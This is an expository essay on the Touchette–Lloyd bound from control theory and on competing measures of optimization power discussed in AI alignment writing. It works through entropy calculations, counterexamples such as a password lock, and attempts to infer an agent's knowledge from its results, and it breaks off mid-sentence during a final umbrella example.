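# The Touchette–Lloyd bound in arguments about optimization power and superintelligence

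## What the theorem says and how to compute its terms

The Touchette–Lloyd bound is a theorem from control theory, the study of how to regulate systems by acting on them. It limits how much uncertainty a controller can remove from a system by acting on it once, and the limit depends on how much the controller knows about the system's state. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, took an interest in the theorem because they were asking more generally how much an agent must know to steer its surroundings.

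With an answer, one could infer that an agent that steers well knows a lot, or that an agent that can't get the information won't steer well, however clever it is. People who cite the theorem on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, mostly make the first inference. In the debate over whether scarce information would hold back a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), people mostly use related reasoning without citing the theorem.

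### Entropy, information and two kinds of policy

Let X be the state of the environment before the agent acts, A the action, and Y the state afterwards. All three are random variables. A fixed rule, the dynamics, gives the probability of each result for each pair of starting state and action; it may or may not involve chance. (The original papers write C where this text has A, and X′ where it has Y.)

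Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Eight equally likely states have an entropy of three bits. A single bit that is 1 with probability 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, because a guess of 0 is usually right. A certain state has zero entropy. The conditional entropy H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows A.

The mutual information I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) is the amount by which knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose X is a random three-bit string and the agent's action copies the first bit. Once the action is known, four strings remain possible, which is two bits of uncertainty, so I(X;A) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

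The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same states:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode draws from P with a code designed for Q. Encoding a fair coin with a code designed for an 80/20 coin takes 0.32 extra bits per toss. The reverse takes 0.28, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. The theorem doesn't require KL divergence, but several related results do. Mutual information is a special case, the divergence of the actual joint distribution of X and A from the one they would have if they were independent.

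A blind policy chooses its action without regard to X, so I(X;A) = 0. "Always press the left button" is blind, and so is "toss a coin to choose a button", even though A then has one bit of entropy. A sighted policy lets the action depend on X. For example, pressing left when the first bit is 0 and right when it is 1 gives I(X;A) = 1. Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems*, Touchette's master's thesis (2000), gives a toaster as an example of a blind controller, since it heats and ejects whether or not there is bread in it, and a thermostat as an example of a sighted one.

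A blind policy can exploit the dynamics and the probability of each starting state. It lacks only information about which state occurred.

### The inequality and its proof

Plenty of systems lose entropy without help from anyone who knows anything. A marble dropped somewhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. So "the entropy fell, therefore the agent knew something" is a bad inference, and the theorem needs a baseline. Call it B, the blind maximum: the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve, from any starting distribution, under the given dynamics. Theorem 10 of Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, then reads:

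H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

Each bit that the agent has about the starting state buys at most one bit of entropy reduction on top of B.

Touchette and Lloyd first proved the result in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), using a physical argument. They enlarged the system until it was closed, so that its total entropy stayed constant, and then accounted for the entropy of its parts. The 2004 proof is more direct and also shows where the bound can be loose.

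Fix an action a, and consider only the cases in which the policy chose it. In those cases the starting state has the distribution p(x|a). The dynamics act on it just as they would if the start had that distribution and the agent followed the blind policy "always do a". No blind policy removes more than B from any start, so

H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B

This holds for every action the policy uses. Averaging over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, gives

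H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

The second term here is the uncertainty about the result for someone who knows which action the agent took. Someone who doesn't know is on average at least as uncertain, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B

which is the theorem.

The theorem is about H(Y), not H(Y|A), which matters because measuring a system makes the observer less uncertain about it without changing the system. Touchette and Lloyd count a system as controlled only to the extent that its entropy falls for everyone, including people who never saw the sensor reading.

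The proof gives something away in two places, and the gap between the two sides of the theorem is exactly the sum of the two losses:

[B − (H(X|A) − H(Y|A))] + I(Y;A)

The bracket is positive when the policy's actions remove less entropy, on the states where it uses them, than the best blind action could remove from its most favorable starting distribution. The other loss, I(Y;A), is positive when the action still carries information about the result. Touchette and Lloyd consider the case where every action removes the same fixed amount of entropy, whether the policy is blind or sighted. In that case, the policy removes as much entropy as its information allows if and only if I(Y;A) = 0.

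### A controller for one bit

The papers' running example has a single bit as its environment and two available actions: leave the bit alone, or flip it. Neither action can turn an uncertain bit into a certain one, so B = 0. (Flipping at random makes things worse. It turns a bit that is 1 with probability 0.2 into a fair coin, and the entropy rises from 0.72 to 1.)

The sighted policy reads the bit with a sensor and flips it if the reading is 1. With a perfect sensor, the bit always ends up as 0. If the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, the agent gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy, which is the most the theorem permits.

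Now let the sensor err with probability e. The final bit is 1 exactly when the sensor was wrong, so H(Y) = h(e), where h(e) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability e. The information gathered is H(A) − h(e). With e = 0.1, h(e) is 0.47, and the rest is arithmetic:

| Chance that X = 1 | Sensor error | H(X) | Bits gathered, I(X;A) | H(Y) | Bits removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
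| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

From a uniform start even the noisy sensor gets full value. When the bit is 1 only a fifth of the time, the agent gathers 0.36 bits and removes 0.25. The missing tenth of a bit is I(Y;A). A reading of 1 is now fairly often a false alarm, so after a flip the bit is wrong 31% of the time, and after no flip less than 3% of the time. Someone who knew the action would know more about the result than someone who didn't. From a uniform start the figure is 10% either way, and the action gives nothing away. (The thesis had this detail wrong and left the uniform case unexplained; the 2004 paper has it right.)

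When the chance of a 1 is only 0.05, the agent has some information but still adds entropy. About two thirds of its flips are now mistakes, so it would do better to leave the bit alone. The theorem limits how much an agent's information can help it reduce entropy, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will reduce entropy at all.

Changing the policy can sometimes recover the loss without gathering more information. Touchette and Lloyd consider a position on a line, which the agent measures with random error and then tries to shift to zero. (Integrals replace the sums in the definition of entropy. B is again 0, because shifting a distribution doesn't narrow it.) If the position and the error follow bell curves of equal width, the sensor supplies half a bit. Shifting by the full reading removes no entropy, because it replaces the original uncertainty with the sensor's error, but shifting by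 half the reading removes the whole half bit. In general, the right fraction is P/(P+N), where P is the variance of the position and N is the variance of the error.

### Computing B

B is the easiest term to get wrong, but random blind policies can be ignored when computing it, because Touchette and Lloyd also prove that some fixed action always does as well as any mixture. One can therefore take each action in turn and find the starting distribution from which it removes the most entropy.

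If the dynamics are deterministic, B is the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of starting states that any one action sends to the same result. This is because the entropy an action removes equals the uncertainty about X that remains given Y. That uncertainty is at most the logarithm of the number of states merged, and it reaches this maximum when the starting state is uniformly distributed over those states. Flipping a bit merges nothing, so B = log₂ 1 = 0. An action that resets any 5-bit string to 00000 merges 32 states, so B = 5. If the reset works only when the agent guesses the string correctly, and a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, then one guess merges at most two states and B = 1.

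When the dynamics are random, computing B requires an actual maximization. As a check, B can't be negative if X and Y range over the same finite set of states, because a uniform start already has the highest possible entropy and no action can raise it.

The maximum runs over all starting distributions, including ones that the agent never meets, because the inequality would be false if it compared the sighted policy only with the best blind policy from the same start. The LessWrong post *Proof Explained* gives a good example. The environment is again a 5-bit string. If the agent's action matches it, the result is 00000; otherwise the result is a random draw from the other 31 strings. Here B = 0, because a wrong guess scrambles the string so much that no blind policy can reduce entropy from any start. The best a blind policy can do is leave entropy unchanged, for instance by playing the matching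 string when the start is certain.

Suppose the actual start is one of two equally likely strings, so H(X) = 1. A policy that sees which string came up always matches it, gathering one bit of information and removing one bit of entropy, the most the bound allows with B = 0. The best blind policy from the same start matches only half the time and leaves an entropy of about 3.48 bits, a reduction of −2.48. If we used that number in place of B, the bound would limit the sighted policy to removing −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, which is false because it removes 1.

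The reason is in the first step of the proof. Once the agent has looked, it faces one known string instead of a gamble between two, and from a known string a blind policy produces no net change in entropy. B has to cover every distribution that the agent's information might leave it with. The post says this point took a long time to appreciate properly.

Touchette had encountered the same trap in 2000, in a section of his thesis called "Controlling a particle in a box: a counterexample?" A particle sits in one of N places in a box, and the agent can push a piston into either half. If the particle is in that half, the piston squeezes it into the corner. If not, the particle ends up anywhere in the box. With N = 16, a sensor that shows which half the particle is in supplies one bit and lets the agent cut the entropy from 4 bits to 1, a reduction of 3 bits. The best blind push from the same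 starting distribution removes about 1.17 bits, so adding the sensor's one bit gives about 2.17, well short of the 3 bits removed with the sensor.

The counterexample disappears with the proper B. A blind push does best when the particle is certain to be in the half that the piston squeezes. In that case the push removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the bound is 3 + 1 = 4 bits and the theorem holds. But the particle had only 4 bits of entropy to begin with, so the theorem rules out nothing here. Because B is a maximum over all starts, it is large if any action is very powerful from any one of them, and the bound may then be true but useless.

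A reader who knows only the paper from 2000 could easily miss all this, because that paper defines the baseline as "the maximum entropy decrease that can be obtained by open-loop control" and doesn't mention the starting distribution. The thesis and the 2004 paper state it explicitly. Touchette adds that for a particular start and policy, the maximum need only cover the actual start and the distributions p(x|a) that remain after each action. This can give a smaller baseline, but computing it requires already knowing the policy.

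### What the model leaves out

Entropy doesn't measure whether an outcome is good or bad. If the one-bit controller's sensor is wrong every time, the bit always ends up as 1 instead of the target 0, yet the final entropy is zero, which is a perfect score. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control and say that control requires more than that. In the 2004 paper they present entropy as one performance measure among several. An engineer might prefer to minimize the distance to a target point, the energy used, or the KL divergence from a target distribution, and someone who wants to mix a system thoroughly would try to raise its entropy. The theorem doesn't automatically apply to these other goals.

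I(X;A) counts any dependence between the action and the starting state, whatever its source. Touchette points out that a controller counts as sighted even if it never looks at the system but calculates its present state from past knowledge. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result, no manipulation of a sensor reading can increase its mutual information with X. Better processing can still help an agent choose a better action, as with the half-sized shift above.

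The model also has no memory and covers a single step, in which the agent gets its information and acts once. Touchette and Lloyd compare this with the memoryless channel, the simplest case in communication theory, and leave controllers that remember, learn or adapt to future work. *Proof Explained* also lists memory as an open problem, along with a version for expected utility (the average value of the outcome on some scale) and knowledge of the dynamics. Knowledge of the dynamics matters if I(X;A) is read as "what the agent knows". An agent with a perfect sensor that flips the bit only when it is 1 has one bit of mutual information with its environment. An agent that flips it only when it is 0 has the same amount, as does a mechanism that has no representation of what flipping does.

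## Choosing a measure of optimization, and what one observed bit buys

A controller whose sensor is always wrong can get a perfect entropy score while producing the wrong result every time. People usually use "optimization" to mean something closer to getting what one wants, and they have proposed several ways to measure that in bits. These measures don't agree, so a conclusion may not follow if the "bits of optimization" come from one definition and the limit comes from a theorem about another.

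### How small a target the agent hits

The best-known measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by the founder of LessWrong. It requires a preference ordering over outcomes and some way of measuring how large the space of outcomes is. For a finite space, counting will do:

OP = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as preferred as the one achieved / number of possible outcomes)

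If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the agent achieved, the optimization power is log₂ 1024 = 10 bits. The second-best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely without the agent, which is rarely true. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong review of several such measures, instead uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. A score of ten bits then means the default chance of doing at least this well was 1 in 1,024. If an action has uncertain results, the review averages the score over them.

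Yudkowsky's example is a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows whether it is set to 1 or 0, and the agent forces it to 1. By the second law of thermodynamics, the bit of entropy removed from the switch has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a single photon of waste heat radiated into space. The agent cares about the switch but not the photon, so it considers the result an improvement. Yudkowsky argues that the second law would rule out optimization if the agent cared equally about every variable.

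The agent in this example never looks at the switch. Forcing the switch to 1 gives the same result from either starting position, so B, the most entropy that any blind policy can remove from any starting distribution, is 1 bit. The entropy falls by 1 bit with I(X;A) = 0, as the Touchette–Lloyd bound allows. If the agent could only flip the switch or leave it alone, B would be 0, and the agent would have to find out the setting before it could lower the entropy. Touchette and Lloyd drew the same contrast in 2000. They also account for the photon: when a blind controller lowers a system's entropy, the entropy of the controller and its surroundings must rise by at least as much.

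Several readers objected that the measure doesn't track anything they would call power or intelligence. One of them, Toby, compared two tasks. In the first, the agent must output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify (all zeros and all ones), so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, yet the song seems much harder.

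Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a human sees the short program that solves it and invents that program without noticing any effort. A searcher that could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed would find the identical bits harder than the song. He would build "impressiveness" from optimization power and many details about how humans search. This is a reasonable defense of the definition, but on this view the score doesn't measure how hard a task was for any particular agent.

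Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't come up heads the next time someone flips it. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy output) to power its checks that the coin is really gone. Its optimization power is slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin would have failed to land heads about half the time anyway. The score can't exceed the negative logarithm of the default chance of the best outcomes, so an easily satisfied goal keeps the score low without limiting the agent's side effects.

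A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization, though both are equally easy to press. The commenter adds that a default distribution might fix this, since a taco is less likely in a desert than in Berkeley, but that finding the right default is most of the original problem.

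Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that an optimizer was at work. A commenter raised the statistical objection that this depends on what an optimizer would have achieved. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### Distance from a reference distribution

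John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, measures optimization without reference to preferences. Let P be the distribution of outcomes with the agent acting and Q a reference distribution. The number of bits of optimization is D(P‖Q), the KL divergence of P from Q. In his example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Tipping the box on its side and shaking it leaves the marble in one of the 4 slots along the bottom. Each of those slots now has probability 1/4 instead of 1/16, so the divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

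If Q is uniform over N states, D(P‖Q) = log₂ N − H(P), which is the entropy removed from a uniform start. With any other reference distribution Q, the divergence and the entropy reduction can differ, and there are many possible references. For a trained neural network, one might compare its outputs with uniformly random ones or with those of an untrained network. If the reference is "the agent does nothing" and the agent brings about an outcome that would otherwise have had zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

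Suppose a piece sits on one of 1,024 squares, ranked from 1 (best) to 1,024 (worst). "Anywhere" means that every square is equally likely:

| Start | Result | Optimization power, by counting | Entropy removed | KL divergence from uniform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere | Square 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Known to be on 700 | Square 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Anywhere | Square 1,024 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
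| Known to be on 1 | Random square from 1 to 4 | 8.85 on average | −2 | 8 |

In the second row, the agent starts from a known state and produces a better state that is also known. It gets the maximum score for optimization power but removes no entropy, because the starting entropy was zero. I(X;A) is also zero, since there is nothing to learn about a state that was already certain. Much ordinary purposeful action is like this, such as picking up a cup and drinking from it when you already know where it is. The Touchette–Lloyd bound concerns only the entropy column, so a 10-bit score in either of the other two columns doesn't by itself imply that the agent observed anything.

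None of these measures accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for one that does, using a utility function (a numerical score for each outcome), but doesn't find a satisfactory one. One attempt measures every utility relative to the worst possible outcome, so including a catastrophe that never happens can make the score arbitrarily low. Another proposal of Wentworth's turns utilities into probabilities and counts the bits needed to describe the outcome. Doubling every utility then doubles the number of bits, although it changes none of the agent's choices.

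### The conjecture and the password

Another comment under the 2008 essay describes a village idiot who gains far more optimization power than Einstein just by learning a short string of characters, the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Wentworth asked more generally how much optimization one observed bit can make possible. He conjectured that observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimization.

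His definition of optimization for this purpose differs from all those above. The agent receives a random goal G, which is a long string of fair coin flips. It makes an observation O, which is independent of the goal, and chooses an action A based on both. The environment then produces an outcome Y from A and O. The amount of optimization is the largest value of I(G;Y) that any policy can achieve. I(G;Y) measures how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone.

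This is a channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry per use. The goal is the message, the action is the signal sent, the observation is the noise on the line, and the outcome is the signal received. Only the sender can see the noise. The conjecture was that letting the sender see it raises the capacity by at most H(O).

Capacity measures the range of things an agent could bring about on request. An agent that always produces the same superb outcome has a capacity of zero, because you can't tell from the outcome which goal it was given. An agent that can force Yudkowsky's switch to either 0 or 1 has a capacity of 1 bit. If it can only force the switch to 1 or leave it alone, its capacity is about 0.32 bits, because an untouched switch is at 1 half the time.

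Wentworth's first example fits the conjecture. The agent observes a fair coin flip and chooses a one-bit action, and the outcome is the XOR of the two bits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. A blind agent has no influence, since the outcome is 50/50 whatever it does. An agent that sees the bit can copy it to get 0 or send the opposite to get 1, so observing one bit raises the capacity from 0 bits to 1 bit. This is the same system as Touchette and Lloyd's one-bit controller.

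Then Wentworth found a counterexample to his own conjecture. A channel can carry a million bits, but only if the agent supplies a random 50-bit password. The action is a guess at the password together with a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is 0. A blind agent guesses right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so its capacity is about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password can send all million bits. Fifty bits of observation therefore add about a million bits of optimization, or 20,000 for each bit observed.

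A single observed bit can yield an even larger gain. Suppose the action is an n-bit number, and the outcome equals that number if its last digit matches a random bit and is 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the bit can convey n − 1 bits, using every digit but the last. A blind agent loses half its messages and conveys about n/2 bits. If n is a million, observing the one bit lets the agent convey about 500,000 more bits.

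Wentworth wondered whether one bit could do much more than double the capacity. It can in the XOR example, where it raises the capacity from 0 to 1, which no amount of doubling could do. The argument for a limit near doubling is that a blind agent can always guess the bit and be right half the time. But in this example a wrong guess delivers the opposite of the message, so the wrong guesses cancel the right ones.

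### Why the theorem survives

The password does not refute the Touchette–Lloyd bound, though it appears to refute both the bound and the conjecture. The author's own calculation, which neither Wentworth nor Touchette and Lloyd give, shows why the bound survives.

Let the environment consist of a random 50-bit password and a register holding a million random bits, so H(X) = 1,000,050 bits. The agent submits a guess and a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the message overwrites the register and the password stays the same. Otherwise, nothing changes.

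An agent that can read the password submits it with a message of all zeros. The register's contents are now certain and the password is as random as before, so H(Y) = 50. The agent has gathered 50 bits of information and removed 1,000,000 bits of entropy.

To find B, take any fixed guess and message. Among the starts where that guess happens to be right, the action sends all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible registers to the same final state, so B = 1,000,000. The theorem then reads

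1,000,000 ≤ 1,000,000 + 50

and holds with 50 bits to spare. (The spare bits are I(Y;A): anyone who knows the guess knows the password that is still sitting there.)

B is so large because it allows for a start in which the password is fixed and a blind agent happens always to send it. From the actual start, a blind agent can remove at most 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, about a billionth of a bit.

So the theorem still holds, but here it doesn't help an observer infer knowledge from results. An observer who saw a million bits of entropy disappear could deduce only that I(X;A) ≥ 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 0. The observer could infer much more by common sense, because a blind agent would have got in only once in 2⁵⁰ attempts.

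### When one bit buys one bit

The slogan "one bit per bit" is correct for entropy when every action is reversible, meaning that it never sends two starting states to the same result. Such an action only relabels the states, so it leaves the entropy unchanged from any start. Touchette and Lloyd note that B is then 0, and the bound becomes

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ I(X;A)

If a controller can only act reversibly, for example by flipping a bit but not by overwriting a register, the entropy it removes is a lower bound on the information it had.

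Wentworth's conjecture fails even when every action is reversible, as a small change to the register example (again the author's own) shows. Suppose the register starts as all zeros, and a correct guess flips whichever of its bits the message specifies. Every action is now reversible, because repeating it restores the original state, so B = 0. An agent that knows the password can still set the register to any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ values on request, while a blind agent almost never changes it. Fifty observed bits again add about a million bits of capacity. The entropy doesn't fall, because for any given goal the agent moves the register from one known value to another. The theorem limits how much uncertainty an agent can remove, and choosing among known states removes none, as in the smaller example in the second row of the table.

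In some systems, a bit of information reduces entropy by less than one bit. Touchette and Lloyd consider a chaotic system in which every available action spreads nearby states apart. If even the action that spreads them least doubles the spread at each step, a controller that doesn't measure the state adds at least one bit of entropy per step. To keep the state within an interval of a given width, the controller must then measure it to within half that width at each step. This takes one bit per step just to keep the entropy from rising, and only further bits can reduce it.

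### Locks and the rest of the world

The password example may seem like a cheat, because somebody had to build the lock. That thought led dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, to ask what else an agent needs. Knowing a bank password or safe combination has effects out of proportion to its length, dr s argues, only because the world is already set up so that this knowledge works as a pivot.

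The post models the world as one string of bits that evolves under a fixed reversible rule. The agent can set one region of the string and read another, and its goal is to write a chosen pattern into a third. Since the rule can't erase anything, the agent also needs "fuel", a supply of bits with known values. The simplest lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. This takes three operations with standard three-bit gates and uses up two fuel bits, which come out looking random.

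The agent must also know the rule. Each of the three operations involves three locations in the string, and in a world of about a million bits a location takes 20 bits to specify. Describing the lock therefore takes 180 bits, though it moves only one. dr s finds that a description written out in full is always longer than the number of bits it lets the agent control. But regular rules compress well. With a four-bit gate, a loop that swaps a block of a thousand bits takes only about 90 bits to describe. The laws of physics are regular in a similar way, which is how people get so much use out of short equations, but the agent can't choose which locks those laws provide.

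If some of the rule is unknown, the agent also gradually loses control, because unknown operations occasionally scramble a bit it was relying on. In the model, the number of usable bits decays exponentially. Even so, dr s agrees with Wentworth that there is no general limit on how much optimization one observed bit can make possible. The constraints are practical and depend on how the world is arranged.

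In a discussion of the objection about locks, Wentworth suggested counting entropy over the whole world, including the agent. A password might then give great power over one part of the world but not over the world as a whole. The register example supports this if the lock has to be reversible. Suppose a correct guess swaps the random register with a million blank bits instead of overwriting it. The register ends up blank and the other bits end up random, so the total entropy stays at 1,000,050 bits. B is a million for the register alone but 0 for the whole system.

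So the choice of X is decisive. Someone who wants one bit per bit can get it by including everything in X, but the bound is then on total entropy, which hardly anyone is trying to reduce. Yudkowsky's agent, for example, didn't care about the photon. Wentworth doubted that he could get a useful theorem this way. If the agent is part of the world, so is its policy, and the information the policy shares with the world is just the policy's own entropy, whether or not the agent has observed anything outside itself.

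## Inferring what an agent knows from what it achieves

With its terms rearranged, the Touchette–Lloyd bound becomes a test for information:

I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(Y) − B

If a policy removes more entropy than any blind policy could, its actions must carry at least as much information about the starting state as the excess entropy removed. To apply this, an observer needs to know the dynamics and the entropy before and after, but doesn't have to look inside the agent or watch its actions. An exposition posted on LessWrong in December 2025 presents the theorem this way, and its sequel is *Proof Explained*.

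### Why anyone wants this inference

An agent with a good model of the world can use it to get results. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, ask whether something that reliably brings about an outcome must contain such a model. They call this question part of the "agent structure problem". *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) gives a practical reason to study it. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training, and people would have a better idea of when to trust a system if its performance revealed how accurate its world model was.

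The December exposition treats mutual information as probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient, and illustrates this by comparing earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without sharing any information with it. The headphones pick up the incoming sound and play an inverted copy, so they share a lot of information with the noise, but few people would say that they understand their surroundings.

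The word "necessary" also needs a qualification, because I(X;A) doesn't count knowledge of what actions do, a large part of what people mean by a world model. For example, a chess game always starts from the same position, so I(X;A) = 0 for the first move, however well the player knows the game.

Conant and Ashby's older good regulator theorem (1970) proves much less than its reputed conclusion, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, it shows only that, under demanding conditions, an entropy-minimizing agent doesn't choose its actions at random. The theorem's interpreters call such a policy a model, even if it takes the same action in every state. The LessWrong post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that behaving like a regulator that first reconstructs the system's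 state doesn't show that anything inside the regulator reconstructs it. The Touchette–Lloyd bound avoids at least the first objection, because a constant policy has no mutual information with anything.

### The five-bit game

Both expositions use a game as an example. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the agent submits a string. If the two match, the computer's string becomes 00000; otherwise it stays the same. This is the guessing reset from the first section, for which B = 1.

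Suppose a policy sees the first four bits and always guesses that the fifth is 1. It is right for the 16 strings that end in 1, which all become 00000. The 16 that end in 0 don't change, and one of them is 00000 already. The result is therefore 00000 with probability 17/32 and each of 15 other strings with probability 1/32:

H(Y) = (17/32) log₂(32/17) + (15/32) × 5 ≈ 2.83

The entropy has fallen by 5 − 2.83 = 2.17 bits. Subtracting B leaves 1.17 bits, so the theorem implies only that the policy has at least 1.17 bits of information, although it actually has 4.

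The same calculation works for policies that see fewer bits, or all five, and fill in the rest with 1s:

| Bits seen | H(Y) | Bits removed | Bits certified, random start | Bits certified, chosen starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

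From a random start, the theorem can't distinguish a policy that sees three of the five bits from one that sees none.

For the four-bit policy, 1.89 of the missing 2.83 bits are I(Y;A), the information the action carries about the result. An observer who also watched the actions could add this back and certify 3.06 bits. But *Proof Explained* notes that someone who knows the actions can usually calculate I(X;A) directly, and the theorem was attractive because it needed only information about the environment.

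A better remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to choose the starting strings. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, H(X) is 4 and the four-bit policy is right every time, so H(Y) = 0 and the theorem certifies 4 − 1 = 3 bits. Neither the policy nor its 4 bits of information have changed. However, the experimenter has to find starting strings that suit the policy.

The inference also depends on the dynamics, and works best in environments where acting blindly achieves nothing. *Proof Explained* also tries the four-bit policy in the scrambling version of the game, where B = 0. From a random start, the policy now removes 1.52 bits, and the theorem certifies all of them. From strings ending in 1, it certifies the full 4 bits.

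### Low entropy is not the goal

So far, the agent has been trying to make the result predictable, which isn't what most agents want. The worst possible result can be perfectly predictable, as it was for the controller whose sensor was always wrong.

A good outcome may also require variety. If a poker player with a fairly strong hand, such as a pair of nines, raises and then faces a larger raise, the game-theoretic strategy is to choose randomly between raising again, calling and folding, each with a set probability. A player who always did the same thing would have lower entropy but would be easy to exploit.

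The obvious fix is to replace entropy with expected utility. Dovetail, the research group behind Harwood and colleagues' paper, listed this as a possible project in *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, along with an extension to several timesteps. Commenters on *Proof Explained* pointed out that the direct version is true but useless.

To see why, write g(x,a) for the average gain in utility when the agent takes action a in state x. A policy's expected gain is an average of these numbers:

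Σ p(x,a) g(x,a)

A policy's expected gain is an average over pairs of starting state and action, so it can't exceed the gain from the best pair, x\* and a\*. A blind policy that always takes a\* achieves that gain in a world that always starts in x\*. The blind maximum is taken over all starting distributions, including this one, so no sighted policy can exceed it from any starting distribution, and the bound holds without the mutual information term.

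In the one-bit environment, suppose utility is 1 if the bit ends as 0 and 0 otherwise. If the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, an agent that sees it can raise expected utility from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. But a blind agent that always flips the bit gains 1 if the bit is certain to start as 1. The first agent's gain of 0.5 is therefore no evidence that it saw anything. Entropy reduction doesn't have this problem, because entropy isn't an average over individual cases. When the starting state is certain, there is no entropy to remove, so a blind policy can't improve its score by starting there.

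Information does help an agent gain utility if the start is held fixed. One commenter had tried to prove a utility version of the theorem and couldn't find a general way to express this. A standard inequality, Pinsker's, does give a rough version (this application is the author's own). If utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's expected utility is d higher than that of the best blind policy from the same start, then

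I(X;A) ≥ 2.89 d²

In the one-bit example, d is 0.5, which gives a lower bound of 0.72 bits when the true value is 1 bit. The bound never exceeds 2.89 bits, so it is far below the true value when success requires a lot of information.

### Steering toward a goal distribution

A research fellow at Dovetail found a stronger result in 2026 by describing the goal as a desired probability distribution over results for each starting state. The policy's loss L is the KL divergence of the goal distribution from the distribution the policy produces, averaged over starting states. An agent that produces exactly the goal distribution has zero loss. This definition covers the poker player, whose goal has high entropy.

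Let L₀ be the smallest loss that a blind policy can achieve. The theorem then says

I(X;A) ≥ L₀ − L − C√L

where C depends on the probabilities of the starting states. The last term is the correction, and it disappears when the agent is perfect. An agent with no loss must have at least L₀ bits of information about the start. The fellow argues that a correction of this kind is unavoidable and not just a product of the method of proof.

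The proof compares the policy with a blind copy that takes each action as often overall as the original does but ignores the state. On average, the KL divergence of the policy's choices from the copy's is exactly I(X;A). Passing the choices through the dynamics can't increase this divergence, so the divergence between the resulting distributions is at most I(X;A). If the policy hits its goal exactly, the blind copy's loss is therefore at most I(X;A), and so L₀ is too. If the policy misses the goal slightly, the resulting error in this bound is at most C√L.

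The fellow's umbrella example shows why this is an improvement. An agent has an errand to run, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. It can go out with an umbrella or without one, or stay at home. The result Y is 1 if the agent goes out suitably equipped and 0 otherwise, and the goal is for Y to be 1 whatever the weather.

Suppose an agent manages this 99% of the time in either weather. The entropy of the weather is 1 bit and the entropy of the result is 0.08 bits, so the agent has removed 0.92 bits. But always staying at home would make Y certain to be 0, which removes the full bit without any information about the weather. B is therefore 1, and the Touchette–Lloyd bound doesn't show that the agent knows anything about the weather.

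The new theorem isn't fooled, because always staying at home is a terrible way to make Y equal 1. The best blind policy is to toss a coin for the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either weather, so L₀ = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The agent's loss is −log₂ 0.99, or 0.0145 bits. By the author's calculation, following the steps of the proof, C can be 1.84 here. The result is

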